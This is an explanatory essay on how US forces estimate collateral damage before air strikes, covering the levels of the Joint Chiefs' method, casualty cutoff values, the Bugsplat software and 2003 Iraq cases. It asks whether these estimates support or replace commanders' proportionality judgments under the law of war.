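# Collateral damage estimation software and commanders' judgment of proportionality

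## What the estimate is for and what the commander must decide

Armed forces use collateral damage estimation (CDE) to predict, before an attack, what harm a weapon will do to the civilians and civilian buildings around a target. Analysts work from tables of weapon effects and population figures, with or without software. The proportionality rule in the law of war prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The estimate covers only the harm, so a commander, usually with a lawyer's advice, has to judge whether it would be excessive. Defenders of modern targeting describe the estimate as an aid to this judgment, but critics suspect that commanders often rely on the estimate instead of making the judgment.

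### From nomination to approval

In a hypothetical case, enemy officers have set up a command post in a two-storey house in a town. A family bakery adjoins the house, and a school stands at the end of the street. Two American documents describe the process such a target would go through. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) is a slide briefing on how a target moves from proposal to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is the standing instruction on the estimate.

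An intelligence analyst first nominates the house as a possible target. Other analysts vet the nomination by checking what the building is, exactly where it stands, what the enemy does there and how much its loss would matter. According to the Joint Staff slides, the intelligence agencies vote on each target. Staff then check the target against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when, how and on whose authority troops may use force. The school is already on the no-strike list, a database of places that forces may not attack unless their protected status changes.

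Next a weaponeer chooses the weapon, fuze, angle and aimpoint that should wreck the command post. An estimation analyst uses that choice to draw the collateral hazard area, the zone around the house within which the weapon poses more than a set level of risk to people or buildings. The bakery lies inside it, so the two try again with a smaller bomb, or with a fuze that delays the explosion until the warhead has buried itself, but they must still achieve the effect the commander wants. The analysis has up to five levels of increasing detail, and only the last produces a number of civilian casualties, dead and injured together. In this example, the number is four. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also require the analyst to warn the commander if no imagery less than 90 days old was available, and to explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind every measure that reduced the predicted harm.

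A legal adviser also reviews the target. On the slides, this review comes before anyone has picked a weapon, so a lawyer who saw the file only then could say whether the house was a lawful target but would have no casualty estimate to weigh. The file therefore needs a second review, for proportionality, when the strike comes up for approval. At that stage the commander hears the briefing, checks whether he or she has the authority to approve the strike or must refer it to a superior, and decides.

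### What the law asks

*Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sets out the proportionality rule. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects or some combination of these, if the harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57, those who plan or decide upon an attack must refrain from launching it if it would breach this rule, and must cancel or suspend it if the disproportion becomes apparent later. For example, if a drone shows a queue forming outside a bakery near the target ten minutes before the bomb is due, someone must judge proportionality again, even if the strike was approved that morning.

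The proportionality rule compares expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage, so the legal test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, not how many people the attack killed.

The United States has not joined the Protocol, but the rule still reaches it through customary law. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, concluded that state practice had made proportionality a customary norm in wars both between and within states. At the drafting conference, France voted against Article 51 because it thought the complexity of the paragraph would hamper defence against an invader, though it entered no reservation to the article when it ratified. Several other states feared that the principle itself endangered civilians but proposed no alternative. The American military accepts the requirement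 in its own instructions. An earlier edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), restates it as part of the law of war, although without the words "concrete and direct".

Distinction is a separate rule, and it concerns whether the house is a lawful target. Under Article 52 a building qualifies only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. If there is doubt about an ordinary dwelling, attackers must presume that it is civilian. A low casualty estimate does not make it lawful to strike a house that fails this test. The Joint Chiefs of Staff remark in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. This weakens any account that puts the estimate at the centre of civilian protection, because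 the calculation assumes the target has been correctly identified.

The rule of precautions, also in Article 57, requires attackers to take all feasible steps to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. It compares possible ways of attacking, while proportionality weighs the harm that remains against the military advantage. A strike that would injure one person for a large advantage may be proportionate but still unlawful if a smaller bomb would have achieved the same result without injuring anyone. The ICRC therefore treats an attack as lawful only when it satisfies both rules. States do not entirely agree on how the rules relate. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (NATO, 2016), the United States insisted that the duty to minimise collateral damage derives from proportionality, not distinction.

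A careful choice of weapon can limit collateral damage without settling whether the target is lawful. The ICRC's *Computer Modelling in Collateral Damage*, a teaching case that reprints parts of a Human Rights Watch investigation, describes an American air attack on Iraq's Ministry of Information in Baghdad in 2003. Aircraft stripped the antennae from the ministry's roof with two non-explosive bombs, of a type that holds 3,700 metal rods. The church next door and the mosque across the street lost little more than windows. The attack is hard to fault as a precaution, but Human Rights Watch called the legality of attacks on media installations questionable, which is a doubt about distinction.

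### Two sides and a comparison

Once the target is lawful and the planners have reduced the harm as far as they can, the commander must still assess the remaining harm, assess the military advantage, and compare the two. Lawyers treat these as distinct problems. Gillard's *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (2018) is entirely about the harm side, and the ICRC's report of an expert meeting, *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, has a separate part on assessing excessiveness.

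The estimate covers part of the harm that the commander must weigh. It predicts immediate damage and, at the last level, casualties among the people analysts expect to be in the affected buildings and spaces. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, it does not account for weapons that malfunction, unknown delivery errors, explosions of ammunition or fuel stored at the target, or people whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as those walking down the street. Some of the bakery's customers belong to that last group. The casualty estimate also leaves out a patient who dies a week later because the blast cut the power to a clinic. Lawyers debate how much of this delayed harm the proportionality rule covers.

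The procedure provides no information about military advantage. Somebody has to judge how the loss of this command post would affect the enemy, how soon the officers would set up another, and whether they are directing tomorrow's assault or only sleeping there. The Joint Staff slides define a "high value target" as one that the enemy commander needs for his mission, and a "high payoff target" as one whose loss would contribute significantly to the success of one's own. These labels rank targets but give the commander no quantity to weigh against four casualties.

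Neither the Protocol nor the American instructions set a ratio of civilian harm to military advantage above which an attack is "excessive". It is hard to see how they could, since lives and the disruption of a headquarters have no common unit. A better estimate makes the expected harm more precise, but the commander must still judge whether that harm is excessive relative to the military advantage.

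### Estimate, threshold and judgment

The casualty cutoff value (officially abbreviated NCV) is the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike must go to a higher authority. It is a matter of policy, separate from both the estimate and the legal judgment. Under the 2015 instruction, the President or the Secretary of Defense sets it in the rules of engagement for an operation, and a regional commander may set it if they have not. At the last level, an estimate above the cutoff is "high" and any other estimate is "low". With a cutoff of ten, four expected casualties at the bakery count as a low estimate.

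The Joint Chiefs of Staff say explicitly that the method can accommodate policy limits stricter than the law and does not change a commander's legal obligations. A strike can therefore fall below the threshold and still be unlawful, or exceed it and be lawful. Suppose again that the threshold is ten expected casualties. A strike on one parked supply truck with eight expected casualties would fall below it but might well be excessive. If a missile launcher were about to fire on a city, a strike to stop it with twelve expected casualties might well be lawful, though the decision would have to be referred up the chain of command.

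In the air campaign of 2003, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to authorise personally any target with an estimate of more than thirty civilian casualties. An official of Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, told Human Rights Watch, in the passage that the ICRC reprints, that his command had listed twenty-four to twenty-eight targets with high estimates, that officers had briefed them up to President Bush, and that the coalition had struck twenty. The threshold evidently sent decisions to higher officials more than it prevented attacks. The account does not cover how anyone reasoned about a strike just below the threshold, with an estimate of twenty-nine.

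American doctrine dropped the cutoff value in 2018, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. Not everyone concerned about civilian harm welcomed the change. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the same outlet that such values force a conversation about what level of casualties is acceptable before forces enter a theatre. The conversation she describes takes place at a high level.

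### Planned strikes and fleeting targets

The strike on the invented house is an example of deliberate targeting, in which staff plan a strike in advance and have days or months for each step. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear during operations and may soon be gone. The same duties apply, but different people carry them out with different tools. The quick version of the estimate, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call field CDE, is typically a spoken call from aircrew, a forward observer or a controller on the ground who directs aircraft. In the instruction, the Joint Chiefs describe it as a "degraded mode" that can increase risk, and ask that somebody in the approval chain be a certified estimation analyst.

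Human Rights Watch found that collateral damage estimates in the Iraq war had worked well for preplanned targets, some of which analysts had assessed many months before the war, but not for emerging targets, especially in attempts to kill Iraqi leaders. A Defense Department source told the organisation that Central Command had not made adequate estimates for all of these emerging targets because it believed it lacked the time. Human Rights Watch concluded that this haste had contributed to excessive civilian casualties. Commanders can therefore lack the information they need because no adequate estimate was made, a different problem from the one critics of calculation usually raise.

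### Two forms of the question

Two commanders could use the estimate for the house, four casualties against a cutoff of ten, in different ways. The first treats it as one input to her decision. She asks what the command post does for the enemy this week, whether waiting until the bakery has closed would have any drawback, and how far the analyst trusts the population figures. She may approve the strike, or she may refuse it because the post is hardly worth four casualties. The second commander sees that four is less than ten, confirms that the lawyer has cleared the target, and approves. Nobody in that headquarters has asked whether four casualties are excessive for this command post, because the threshold seemed to settle the question. If both commanders approve, their logs have the same entry, even though only the first weighed the casualties against the value of the target.

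Official texts describe the estimate as an aid to the commander's judgment, but some passages give it more weight. The 2009 instruction calls the result "merely an estimate to assist a commander", and both American editions add that other factors may outweigh it. The French joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents the method as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework". But the Joint Chiefs of Staff also write that after a low estimate "the methodology supports engagement of the desired target", and that the method should not be the sole justification for delaying fire on a legal military target. A low estimate therefore counts in favour of an attack, but a high one should not be the only reason to delay it. The procedure ends with a single question about whether the effects are excessive in relation to the expected advantage and whether the decision must go to the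 next level of command. Once the estimate is complete, the second part can be answered quickly, and a hurried staff could easily treat that answer as settling the first part too.

The second headquarters' approach can be defended. Whoever set the cutoff at ten may have already done the weighing, with more time and a wider view than a duty officer has at night. But the test in Article 51 depends on the advantage of a particular attack, which nobody can know when writing rules for a whole campaign. According to the Joint Staff slides, the rules of engagement for strikes in Afghanistan based permission on the type of target as well as the estimate, which may partly answer this objection. Type is still only a rough guide to advantage, because two command posts of the same type can differ enormously in value on a given day.

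Approvals look alike in the log under both forms, so other evidence is needed to tell them apart. Refusals below the cutoff would favour the first form, especially if the stated reason was that the target mattered too little. In April 2003, Major General Stanley McChrystal described a similar case, in which soldiers under fire from the Grand Mosque in Najaf did not shoot back, although he said the mosque had lost its legal protection. His account is limited as evidence because it includes no casualty estimate and he gave it at a press briefing. If commanders approved low-estimate strikes on a single lookout as often as on a brigade headquarters, that would favour the second form. So would approvals that rose with the cutoff while the targets stayed equally important, although a higher cutoff also lets more junior officers decide, and they may judge differently. Estimates that bunch just under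 the cutoff are harder to interpret, because staff may have been aiming to stay under it or taking exactly the precautions the law demands.

No single kind of source covers all of this. American and European manuals and published doctrine set out what should happen, and the history of the software shows what its designers chose to show users. Court decisions and philosophical arguments bear on what a proper weighing would be. Experiments can vary casualties and military advantage separately, which is impossible in war, but the participants know that nobody will die. Legal advisers and commanders can explain their reasons in interviews, though they have an interest in making those reasons look good. Casualty records may show that harm decreased where forces used estimates, but not why. Investigators of individual strikes can see the file, mostly after something has gone wrong. Insiders, as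 in the Israeli case, describe what people did under pressure, but outsiders can seldom check their accounts.

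## How the American manuals compute the estimate

To produce the estimate, American analysts measure distances on an image, look up radii in a table and, in harder cases, multiply floor area by population density. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the method in a February 2009 instruction, which replaced a 2007 manual and was revised in 2012 and 2015. The 2015 version contains the whole procedure, including the worksheet for estimating casualties, but not the radius for each weapon. The tables of radii are on a secret Defense Department network, so outsiders cannot check them. Because the method has been revised so often, the rules in force today may differ in detail.

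### Five questions

The Joint Chiefs of Staff build the method around five questions that someone must answer before any attack:

1. Has anyone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings, human shields or serious environmental hazards within reach of the weapon?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
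4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Are the effects on civilians excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and must the decision go to the next level of command?

The first question in the Joint Staff's 2009 slides was whether "I" can identify the object. The Joint Chiefs later reworded it because identifying the object is not primarily the estimation analyst's job. The analyst now confirms that someone else has identified the target, and stops if nobody has.

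Analysts work through the questions in five levels. At level 1 they answer the first two. At levels 2 to 4 they address the third by looking for a weapon and a method of attack that would keep civilians out of range. At level 5 they estimate casualties. An analyst who gets a low result at one level can stop there.

### The radius and the hazard area

The collateral effects radius combines two distances: how far from the explosion the warhead is dangerous, and how far from the intended point the explosion may happen. The second distance has two sources of error. A weapon may miss its aimpoint, and the staff may have the target's position slightly wrong. For the miss, the Joint Chiefs of Staff use the radius of the circle around the aimpoint in which 90 percent of weapons should fall (CE90). For the position, they use the radius within which the target's true location lies 90 percent of the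 time (TLE90). The total error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

If, for example, the miss is 6 metres and the position error is 8 metres, the total error is 10 metres. Adding the two would give 14 metres and overstate the error, because both seldom reach their limits in the same direction at once. The 90 percent figure means that about one weapon in ten should land outside its error circle even when nothing malfunctions.

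A technical group drawn from the armed services publishes the radii, which it bases on weapons tests, combat observations and physics-based computer models. It rounds the values up, and for guided bombs it assumes the least accurate guidance system available for each warhead. Analysts draw the radius around the aimpoint, or outward from the edge of the target if they don't yet know where the weapon will strike. The area inside is the collateral hazard area.

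The analyst then compares the radius with the distance to the nearest civilian object. The result is "low" if the radius is no greater than that distance and "high" if it is greater. After a "high" result at levels 1 to 4, the analyst moves to the next level, so only level 5 can produce a final result of "high".

### Levels 1 to 4

| Level | What the analyst considers | Threshold that sets the radius | Restriction after a low result |
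|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any conventional weapon in the American inventory | Under 10 percent probability of a serious wound to a person standing in the open | None |
| 2 | Precision-guided weapons as a class | Same | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | Same | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius, and any fuze setting assumed |
| 4 | A particular warhead, usually exploding underground or inside the target | Under 1 percent structural damage from blast | That warhead and fuze setting |
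| 5 | People in the affected buildings and spaces | The casualty cutoff value | Time of day, if needed |

Level 1 involves the most checks. The analyst outlines the target, confirms that the rules of engagement permit an attack on it, and checks whether civilians also use or run it. A power station that supplies both an army and a town is "dual-use" and goes to level 5 regardless of the distances. The analyst draws a very large radius and searches the image inside it for civilian objects. Small buildings count unless they are clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen or a house without a roof. If the attack might damage a chemical plant or a dam inside the radius, specialist agencies model the poisonous cloud or the flood and add their own casualty figure to the total.

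Level 2 applies only to guided weapons, so analysts considering unguided bombs or artillery skip it. At level 3 they choose a warhead and a fuze, and the fuze matters a great deal. A bomb that explodes on the surface throws fragments a long way. A bomb with a delay fuze buries itself or enters the target building before it explodes, so the earth or the walls absorb most of the fragments. The main danger then comes from debris thrown out of the crater, and the radius is usually smaller.

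Level 4 bases its radii on damage to buildings instead of injury to people in the open. The Joint Chiefs of Staff assume that civilians near the target are indoors, where walls partly shield them from fragments and the main danger is that the building collapses. The analyst classifies nearby structures by their resistance to blast and looks up a radius for each type, or for the weakest. One passage gives the threshold as less than 1 percent structural damage, and another gives it as less than 1 percent probability of such damage, which is a different quantity. The Joint Chiefs also concede that nobody has characterised the effects of blast-driven debris, although it has proved a significant hazard to civilians in operations.

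The other mitigation techniques follow the same logic. Most of a bomb's lethal effects travel forward along its path, so a pilot can approach on a heading that directs them away from civilians. If a wall or another building shields a civilian object, the analyst can leave that object out of the casualty estimate. Planners can also move the aimpoint to the side of the target farthest from civilians. A fuze that bursts the weapon in the air reduces blast damage to buildings, which protects civilians inside, but sprays more fragments over anyone outside.

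Each restriction also makes the attack harder. A buried bomb may fail to destroy the target, and a fixed heading may take an aircraft over air defences. The Joint Chiefs therefore describe the method as a way to balance risk to civilians against risk to the mission and risk to friendly forces. This differs from proportionality, despite the similar wording, because "risk to the mission" is the risk that the attack will fail, which doesn't depend on the target's military importance. The risk is the same for a corps headquarters and a shed containing a radio if both are equally hard to hit.

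### What a low result leaves unsaid

The thresholds at levels 1 to 4 allow some risk. Suppose thirty people are standing at an outdoor market just beyond the level 3 radius, and each has a 9 percent chance of a serious wound. On average the attack would seriously wound 2.7 of them. The analyst would still call the result low and end the analysis there, so nobody would estimate the number of casualties.

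A chart in the Joint Staff slides leaves out this risk. It marks levels 1 to 4 "NO" for both structural damage and casualties, and only level 5 "YES" for both. This may be reasonable shorthand for a briefing, since the chance of harm falls quickly with distance and the published radii are cautious. But a commander who learned the method from that chart would think a low result at level 3 meant no casualties, when it means that the probability of a serious wound at the edge of the hazard area is below a limit someone else chose.

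### Counting casualties

Analysts go to level 5 when they cannot get a low result any other way. They also go there automatically in some cases, such as when the target is dual-use or when the enemy has forced or tricked civilians into acting as human shields. American policy treats people who deliberately place themselves in the line of fire as participants in the fighting, and analysts leave them out of the estimate. If nobody knows whether human shields are there willingly, analysts must count them as protected.

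The analyst lists each civilian building or open space that lies at least partly within the relevant radius and has no shielding, then multiplies its floor area by the fraction inside the radius to get the affected area. Reference tables give the number of people per 1,000 square feet for each type of place, such as flats, schools, restaurants and warehouses, by day, by night and during occasional events like religious holidays. Regional commands are responsible for these tables, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research centre, compiles them.

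The last input is the casualty factor, the fraction of the people present who are likely to be killed or injured. It has only two values, 1.0 and 0.25. The analyst draws a second circle at half the radius. A building that reaches into this inner circle gets a factor of 1.0, and a building that only the outer ring touches gets 0.25. Outdoor places within the radius always get 1.0. For each place, the Joint Chiefs of Staff give this formula:

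casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The analyst totals the results separately for day, night and occasional events, adds any human shields and any casualties estimated with the specialist models, and rounds up.

Here is an example in which every value is invented. The target is an enemy radio station. An eight-storey office block stands 40 metres from the aimpoint, and the level 4 radius for the chosen bomb is 45 metres. Since 45 is more than 40, the level 4 result is high and the analyst has to count. Each floor measures 150 by 40 feet, so the building has 48,000 square feet in all. The circle covers about a quarter of each floor, which makes the affected area 12,000 square feet, or twelve units of 1,000. Half the radius is 22.5 metres, so the whole building lies in the outer ring and the factor is 0.25. If the table gives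 two people per unit at night and five by day, then:

- Night: 12 × 2 × 0.25 = 6 casualties
- Day: 12 × 5 × 0.25 = 15 casualties

Because the factor has only two values, a small change in distance can make the estimate jump. If the aimpoint moved so that the nearest wall was 22 metres away instead of 23, the factor would rise from 0.25 to 1.0, and the night estimate would rise from 6 to 24 even with the same affected area. The danger to the people inside doesn't quadruple over one metre. The simplified rule lets different analysts get the same answer quickly, and it also gives planners a strong reason to shift the aimpoint slightly. That shift is often a real precaution, but the estimate will fall by more than the danger does.

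Population density is an even weaker input. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, no precise means exists to predict who will be where, and analysts must never present the result as a precise "casualty count". The table lists what the Joint Chiefs call standard maximum densities for each activity, which should raise the estimate. If surveillance shows that the offices are empty after eight, or a commander on the ground has a better idea of the numbers inside, the analyst uses that information instead of the table. The refined estimate holds only as long as someone keeps the information current.

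### How the cutoff works

Suppose the rules of engagement set the casualty cutoff value at ten. If any one of the estimates for a target is at or below the cutoff, the analyst calls the whole target low and restricts the attack to the period that estimate covers. The estimates for the office block are six casualties at night and fifteen by day, so the analyst records "CDE 5 Low", with six casualties and the restriction "Night attack only". That result does not allow a daytime attack, and the target does not go up the chain of command for approval.

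A strike needs higher approval when every estimate exceeds the cutoff. If the cutoff is five and the estimates are six and fifteen, for example, the result is "CDE 5 High". The strike then goes through the Sensitive Target Approval and Review process, in which the Secretary of Defense or the President must approve it unless they have delegated that authority.

In the first case, the cutoff moved the attack to an hour when fewer people were in the offices, which reduced expected casualties by nine without anyone weighing them against the military advantage. That is a precaution in the legal sense, and a rule may secure it more reliably than a tired officer would. But the rule can't determine whether the remaining six expected casualties are too many. That depends on the military advantage of attacking the radio station, which the analyst's result doesn't take into account. The result would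 be the same if the station had already stopped transmitting.

The result is also very sensitive to the density figure. With 3.3 people per unit at night, the formula gives 9.9, which rounds up to ten, and the target is rated low. With 3.4 people, it gives 10.2, which rounds up to eleven. Both estimates now exceed the cutoff, and the decision may go as far as the President. No population table is accurate to a tenth of a person per 1,000 square feet, so near the cutoff, a difference too small to measure can determine who makes the decision.

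At the earlier levels, a "low" estimate means that no civilian object lies inside the hazard area, but at level 5 it means that civilians are inside the area and the expected casualties do not exceed the number set for the operation. An estimate of ten people killed or injured can therefore be "low" in one operation and "high" in another, even with the same bomb and building.

The result can leave out damage to property entirely. If an attack is certain to damage a power line that serves civilians, and no other civilian object affects the estimate, the Joint Chiefs of Staff direct the analyst to record "CDE 5 Low". The proportionality rule covers damage to civilian objects as well as casualties, but a commander who reads only this result would not learn that a town might lose its electricity.

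Every "CDE 5 High" target is sensitive, but a target may also be sensitive because an attack could release toxic chemicals, send fragments across a border or cause political trouble. A strike on such a target may need approval from a higher authority even when the casualty estimate is below the cutoff.

### Estimates in the field

A field estimate is the quick version used for fleeting targets. The person on the spot uses the same ideas and reference tables but normally has no authority to use level 4, so a ground controller usually cannot rely on the smaller radius that comes from classifying walls and burying the bomb. This restriction may not matter in an open area, but in a town, where there is nearly always a building within the level 3 radius, it removes the step most likely to produce a low result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for a record of each field estimate so that others can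 review it later, and they let each regional commander decide who may make one.

Moving vehicles are harder to assess because the analyst must apply the same comparison of radius and distance to the place where the vehicle will be when the weapon explodes. That depends on the vehicle's speed, the weapon's flight time and any delay between permission and launch. The Joint Chiefs sensibly suggest drawing the radius around the civilian buildings along the road instead, and trying to strike the vehicle in the gaps. The tables are still based on the total error for a fixed target, so the analyst has to allow for the difference by being cautious.

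### What the method leaves out

The estimate leaves out malfunctions and unpredictable passers-by, as well as explosions of ammunition or fuel at the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say they exclude these explosions because nobody can measure or predict them consistently, and they tell commanders only to "remain cognizant" of the extra risk. This is a large gap for an attack on a weapons store, where a second explosion can be expected.

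Analysts exclude passers-by from the estimate, but they must count people outdoors if intelligence makes their presence predictable. The Joint Chiefs give a football match, a parade and rush-hour traffic as examples. A queue outside a bakery belongs in the estimate if a week of drone surveillance has shown it there every morning. If nobody has watched the street, the same people count as unpredictable and add nothing to the total, so less surveillance can produce a lower casualty estimate for the same street.

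The Joint Chiefs require no estimate for many direct-fire weapons, which a gunner or pilot aims straight at the target. The exempt weapons include tank guns, heavy machine guns, small aircraft rockets and aircraft cannon up to 105 millimetres. The Joint Chiefs reason that the danger to bystanders comes from where the rounds scatter, not from how far each explosion reaches, so a radius would be the wrong measure. The proportionality rule still applies to these weapons, so a commander who approves cannon fire at a house beside a bakery has to weigh civilian harm without a number. This suggests that the number is not essential to the judgment under American doctrine.

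The method also has no values beyond level 3 for cluster munitions or extended-range shells, and it leaves out the ranging shots that artillery fires before it hits the target. The published radii assume rolling terrain and soft soil, so the true radius can be significantly larger on flat open ground.

It is hard to say whether these methods make the estimate too high or too low. Rounded-up radii, worst-case guidance errors and maximum densities raise it, while leaving out unseen pedestrians, secondary explosions and malfunctions lowers it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the estimate a "conservative" characterisation of risk, which seems fair for people inside mapped buildings but less convincing for a crowded street next to a fuel depot. A commander who treats the estimate as an upper limit could badly underestimate the harm.

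### The warnings

The Joint Chiefs write that neither analysts nor commanders should take the values for "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". Other factors may outweigh the estimate, they say, including the operational objectives, the law of war, the characteristics of the target, the risk to friendly forces and strategic risk. They also describe estimates as perishable, because the situation around a target changes.

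When analysts brief the commander on uncertainties, aloud or on a graphic, they must also say how good the supporting information is. If buildings near the target differ in strength, the casualty estimate can depend on whether the analyst uses the nearest building or the weakest one. The analyst must tell the commander which assumptions went into the estimate.

The standard format for the result makes this advice harder to follow. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's quick guide, the final line has fields for the level, the word "low" or "high", the class of weapon, the restrictions, a recommended heading and, where needed, the casualty estimate, but none for a range or a degree of confidence. The office block would appear as six casualties at night, although a modest error in the density table could make it three or twelve. The commander learns of this uncertainty only if somebody mentions it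 or writes it elsewhere, and staff in a busy headquarters are most likely to pass on just the short line.

### Two questions in one sentence

A hurried staff answering the fifth question can treat the decision about referral as if it also settled whether the harm would be excessive. The method makes this easier because a staff officer can decide on referral by comparing the estimate with the cutoff, while the instruction has no table, worksheet or level for judging the target's military value.

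The instruction itself contains an example of this. In the appendix on level 5, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the casualty estimate answers the fourth and fifth questions, but they then restate the fifth as only whether the decision must go to the next level of command, omitting the question about excessive harm. A little later they call the cutoff the "primary decision aid", which a commander uses to determine whether the rules of engagement allow the attack and who may approve it.

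One innocent explanation is that the appendix is for analysts, who are not supposed to decide whether harm is excessive. The appendix also restates the proportionality rule, this time with the words "concrete and direct". In the guidance on cyber operations, the Joint Chiefs describe estimation as "separate and distinct from proportionality analysis". Anyone who reads the whole instruction would know that the commander still has to make a judgment, but people who mostly see the worksheet and the flow chart might not.

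The five questions apply to every target, but the procedure takes up the fifth only at level 5, and a low result at an earlier level ends the analysis before then. This is defensible where the expected harm is close to nothing, because almost any real military advantage would outweigh it. It is harder to defend near the thresholds, as with the thirty people at the market, because the commander receives no casualty figure and no prompt to ask for one.

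The two editions give the estimate different purposes. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told regional commanders to apply the method to the rules of engagement and to guidance from higher authorities. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs told them to apply it "during the evaluation of proportionality and military necessity". The newer wording implies that such an evaluation takes place but does not explain how a commander should carry it out.

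The training list in the 2015 edition leaves open whether a low estimate satisfies the legal requirement of proportionality. Students must be able to explain a commander's responsibility for proportionality decisions, the factors that affect those decisions, and how a low result at level 2, 3, 4 or 5 addresses the requirement. An instructor could reasonably answer that a low result at level 2 means the expected harm is very small. But a low result at level 5 can include ten casualties, so the correct answer there would have to be that the result doesn't address proportionality until someone has considered the target's value.

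## From Bugsplat to integrated targeting software

Analysts could follow the American manuals by hand, but they have used computer models since at least the 2003 invasion of Iraq. New software has changed what the person approving a strike sees and how soon they see it. The casualty cutoff value developed over the same years, and one officer who was there at the start says it was partly meant to end arguments with lawyers.

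### The Al Firdos bunker

Before dawn on 13 February 1991, American stealth bombers hit a hardened bunker in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad with guided bombs, killing more than 400 people. *An Analysis of the Al Firdos Bunker Strike* (West, 2020) says American officials regarded the bunker as a command post that had grown busier in the preceding weeks. They did not know that civilians sheltered on the top floor at night.

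The mistake was about who was inside, so a better model of the explosion would not have helped. The military responded by changing who approved strikes. The air war analyst William Arkin, who visited Iraq after the war, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Smarter' bombs still hit civilians* that further targets in downtown Baghdad then needed approval from Washington. That rule was based on the target's location, regardless of how many people might die.

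Civilian deaths in later wars kept the Pentagon under pressure. Investigators attributed more than 500 to the 78 days of air strikes on Serbia in 1999, and more than 800 to the first four months of American bombing in Afghanistan. The Seattle Times' *'Bugsplat' computer program aims to limit civilian deaths at targets* (2003) reported both figures and introduced the air force's new software to the public a month before the invasion of Iraq.

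### Bugsplat

Until then, planners had drawn a circle around a target to show how far a bomb's effects might reach. Bugsplat replaced the circle with an irregular blob, like a squashed insect. The program based the blob's shape on the type and size of the bomb, the aircraft and its altitude, and the terrain or structure the bomb would hit. A run took five to ten minutes. If planners doubted the result, they could send the case to the analysis centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, that had developed the program, but an answer took at least four hours. The air force soon renamed Bugsplat the Fast Assessment Strike Tool – Collateral Damage, or FAST-CD.

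The new shape could make planners either more or less cautious. A house that lay inside the old circle might lie outside the blob, because most fragments would fly the other way. Officials told The Seattle Times that the program could therefore embolden commanders to order bigger bombs than they would with a cruder model. Brigadier General Kelvin Coppock, the intelligence director of Air Combat Command, expected to hit the targets he wanted "with confidence that we're not going to cause collateral damage". Nobody had yet used the program in combat. A bigger bomb added little danger to the house if the predicted pattern was right, but planners no longer had the circle's safety margin to protect against an error.

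Brigadier General Charles Dunlap, the senior air force lawyer at the base where Coppock worked, was warier. He called such programs great tools but said that commanders "can't abdicate to computers these kinds of decisions". He added that the software would record the options a commander had, and that commanders who departed from its output would have to explain themselves later. This makes commanders more accountable, but it also gives them a reason to accept the output, since Dunlap mentioned no such duty for those who followed it.

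The Joint Chiefs of Staff kept the radius as the basis of the standard method instead of adopting the irregular shape, and accounted for the direction of the blast through the aircraft's heading.

### The leadership strikes of 2003

For planned targets in Iraq, staff used the software alongside a rule that they send estimates above thirty casualties to Donald Rumsfeld. A Central Command official said the review of high-casualty targets began with more than 11,000 aimpoints. Staff dropped many of them and changed the plan of attack for many others, leaving about two dozen that went to the President. Most of the reduction in expected harm therefore happened before anyone senior had to weigh that harm. Another official told Human Rights Watch that planners first considered the effect they wanted, then the smallest weapon that would achieve it, and that collateral damage "may become one of the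 considerations" during this process.

Attempts to kill Iraqi leaders went much worse. Human Rights Watch found that none of these air strikes achieved its objective and that they killed dozens of civilians, according to Mother Jones' *The U.S. Military's Assassination Problem*. The Human Rights Watch report on the war gives the details, and the ICRC's *Conduct of the air war* includes a long extract from it.

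On 7 April 2003 a bomber dropped four 2,000-pound bombs on a house in the al-Mansur district of Baghdad, where intelligence suggested that Saddam Hussein was meeting one or both of his sons. The strike came forty-five minutes after the tip and killed an estimated eighteen civilians. The location reportedly came from an intercepted satellite phone, and the manufacturer said that such phones gave positions accurate only to within 100 metres. Half of the bombs of this type should land within 13 metres of the aimpoint. The crew could therefore be fairly sure of hitting the chosen house, but the phone could have been anywhere in an area almost sixty times as large as the one in which half the bombs should land. Even a perfect blast model would have estimated only the danger around the chosen house, and Saddam may never have been there.

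Two days earlier, aircraft had bombed a house in Basra to try to kill Ali Hassan al-Majid, the general known as "Chemical Ali". The bomb that hit was probably a 500-pound laser-guided bomb, the smallest guided bomb available, but it also destroyed the houses on either side and killed seventeen civilians. Al-Majid was not there, and coalition forces captured him in August. In this case there was an estimate, and Human Rights Watch inferred that it had allowed for a high level of civilian harm and that someone may have approved the strike because al-Majid seemed so valuable a target.

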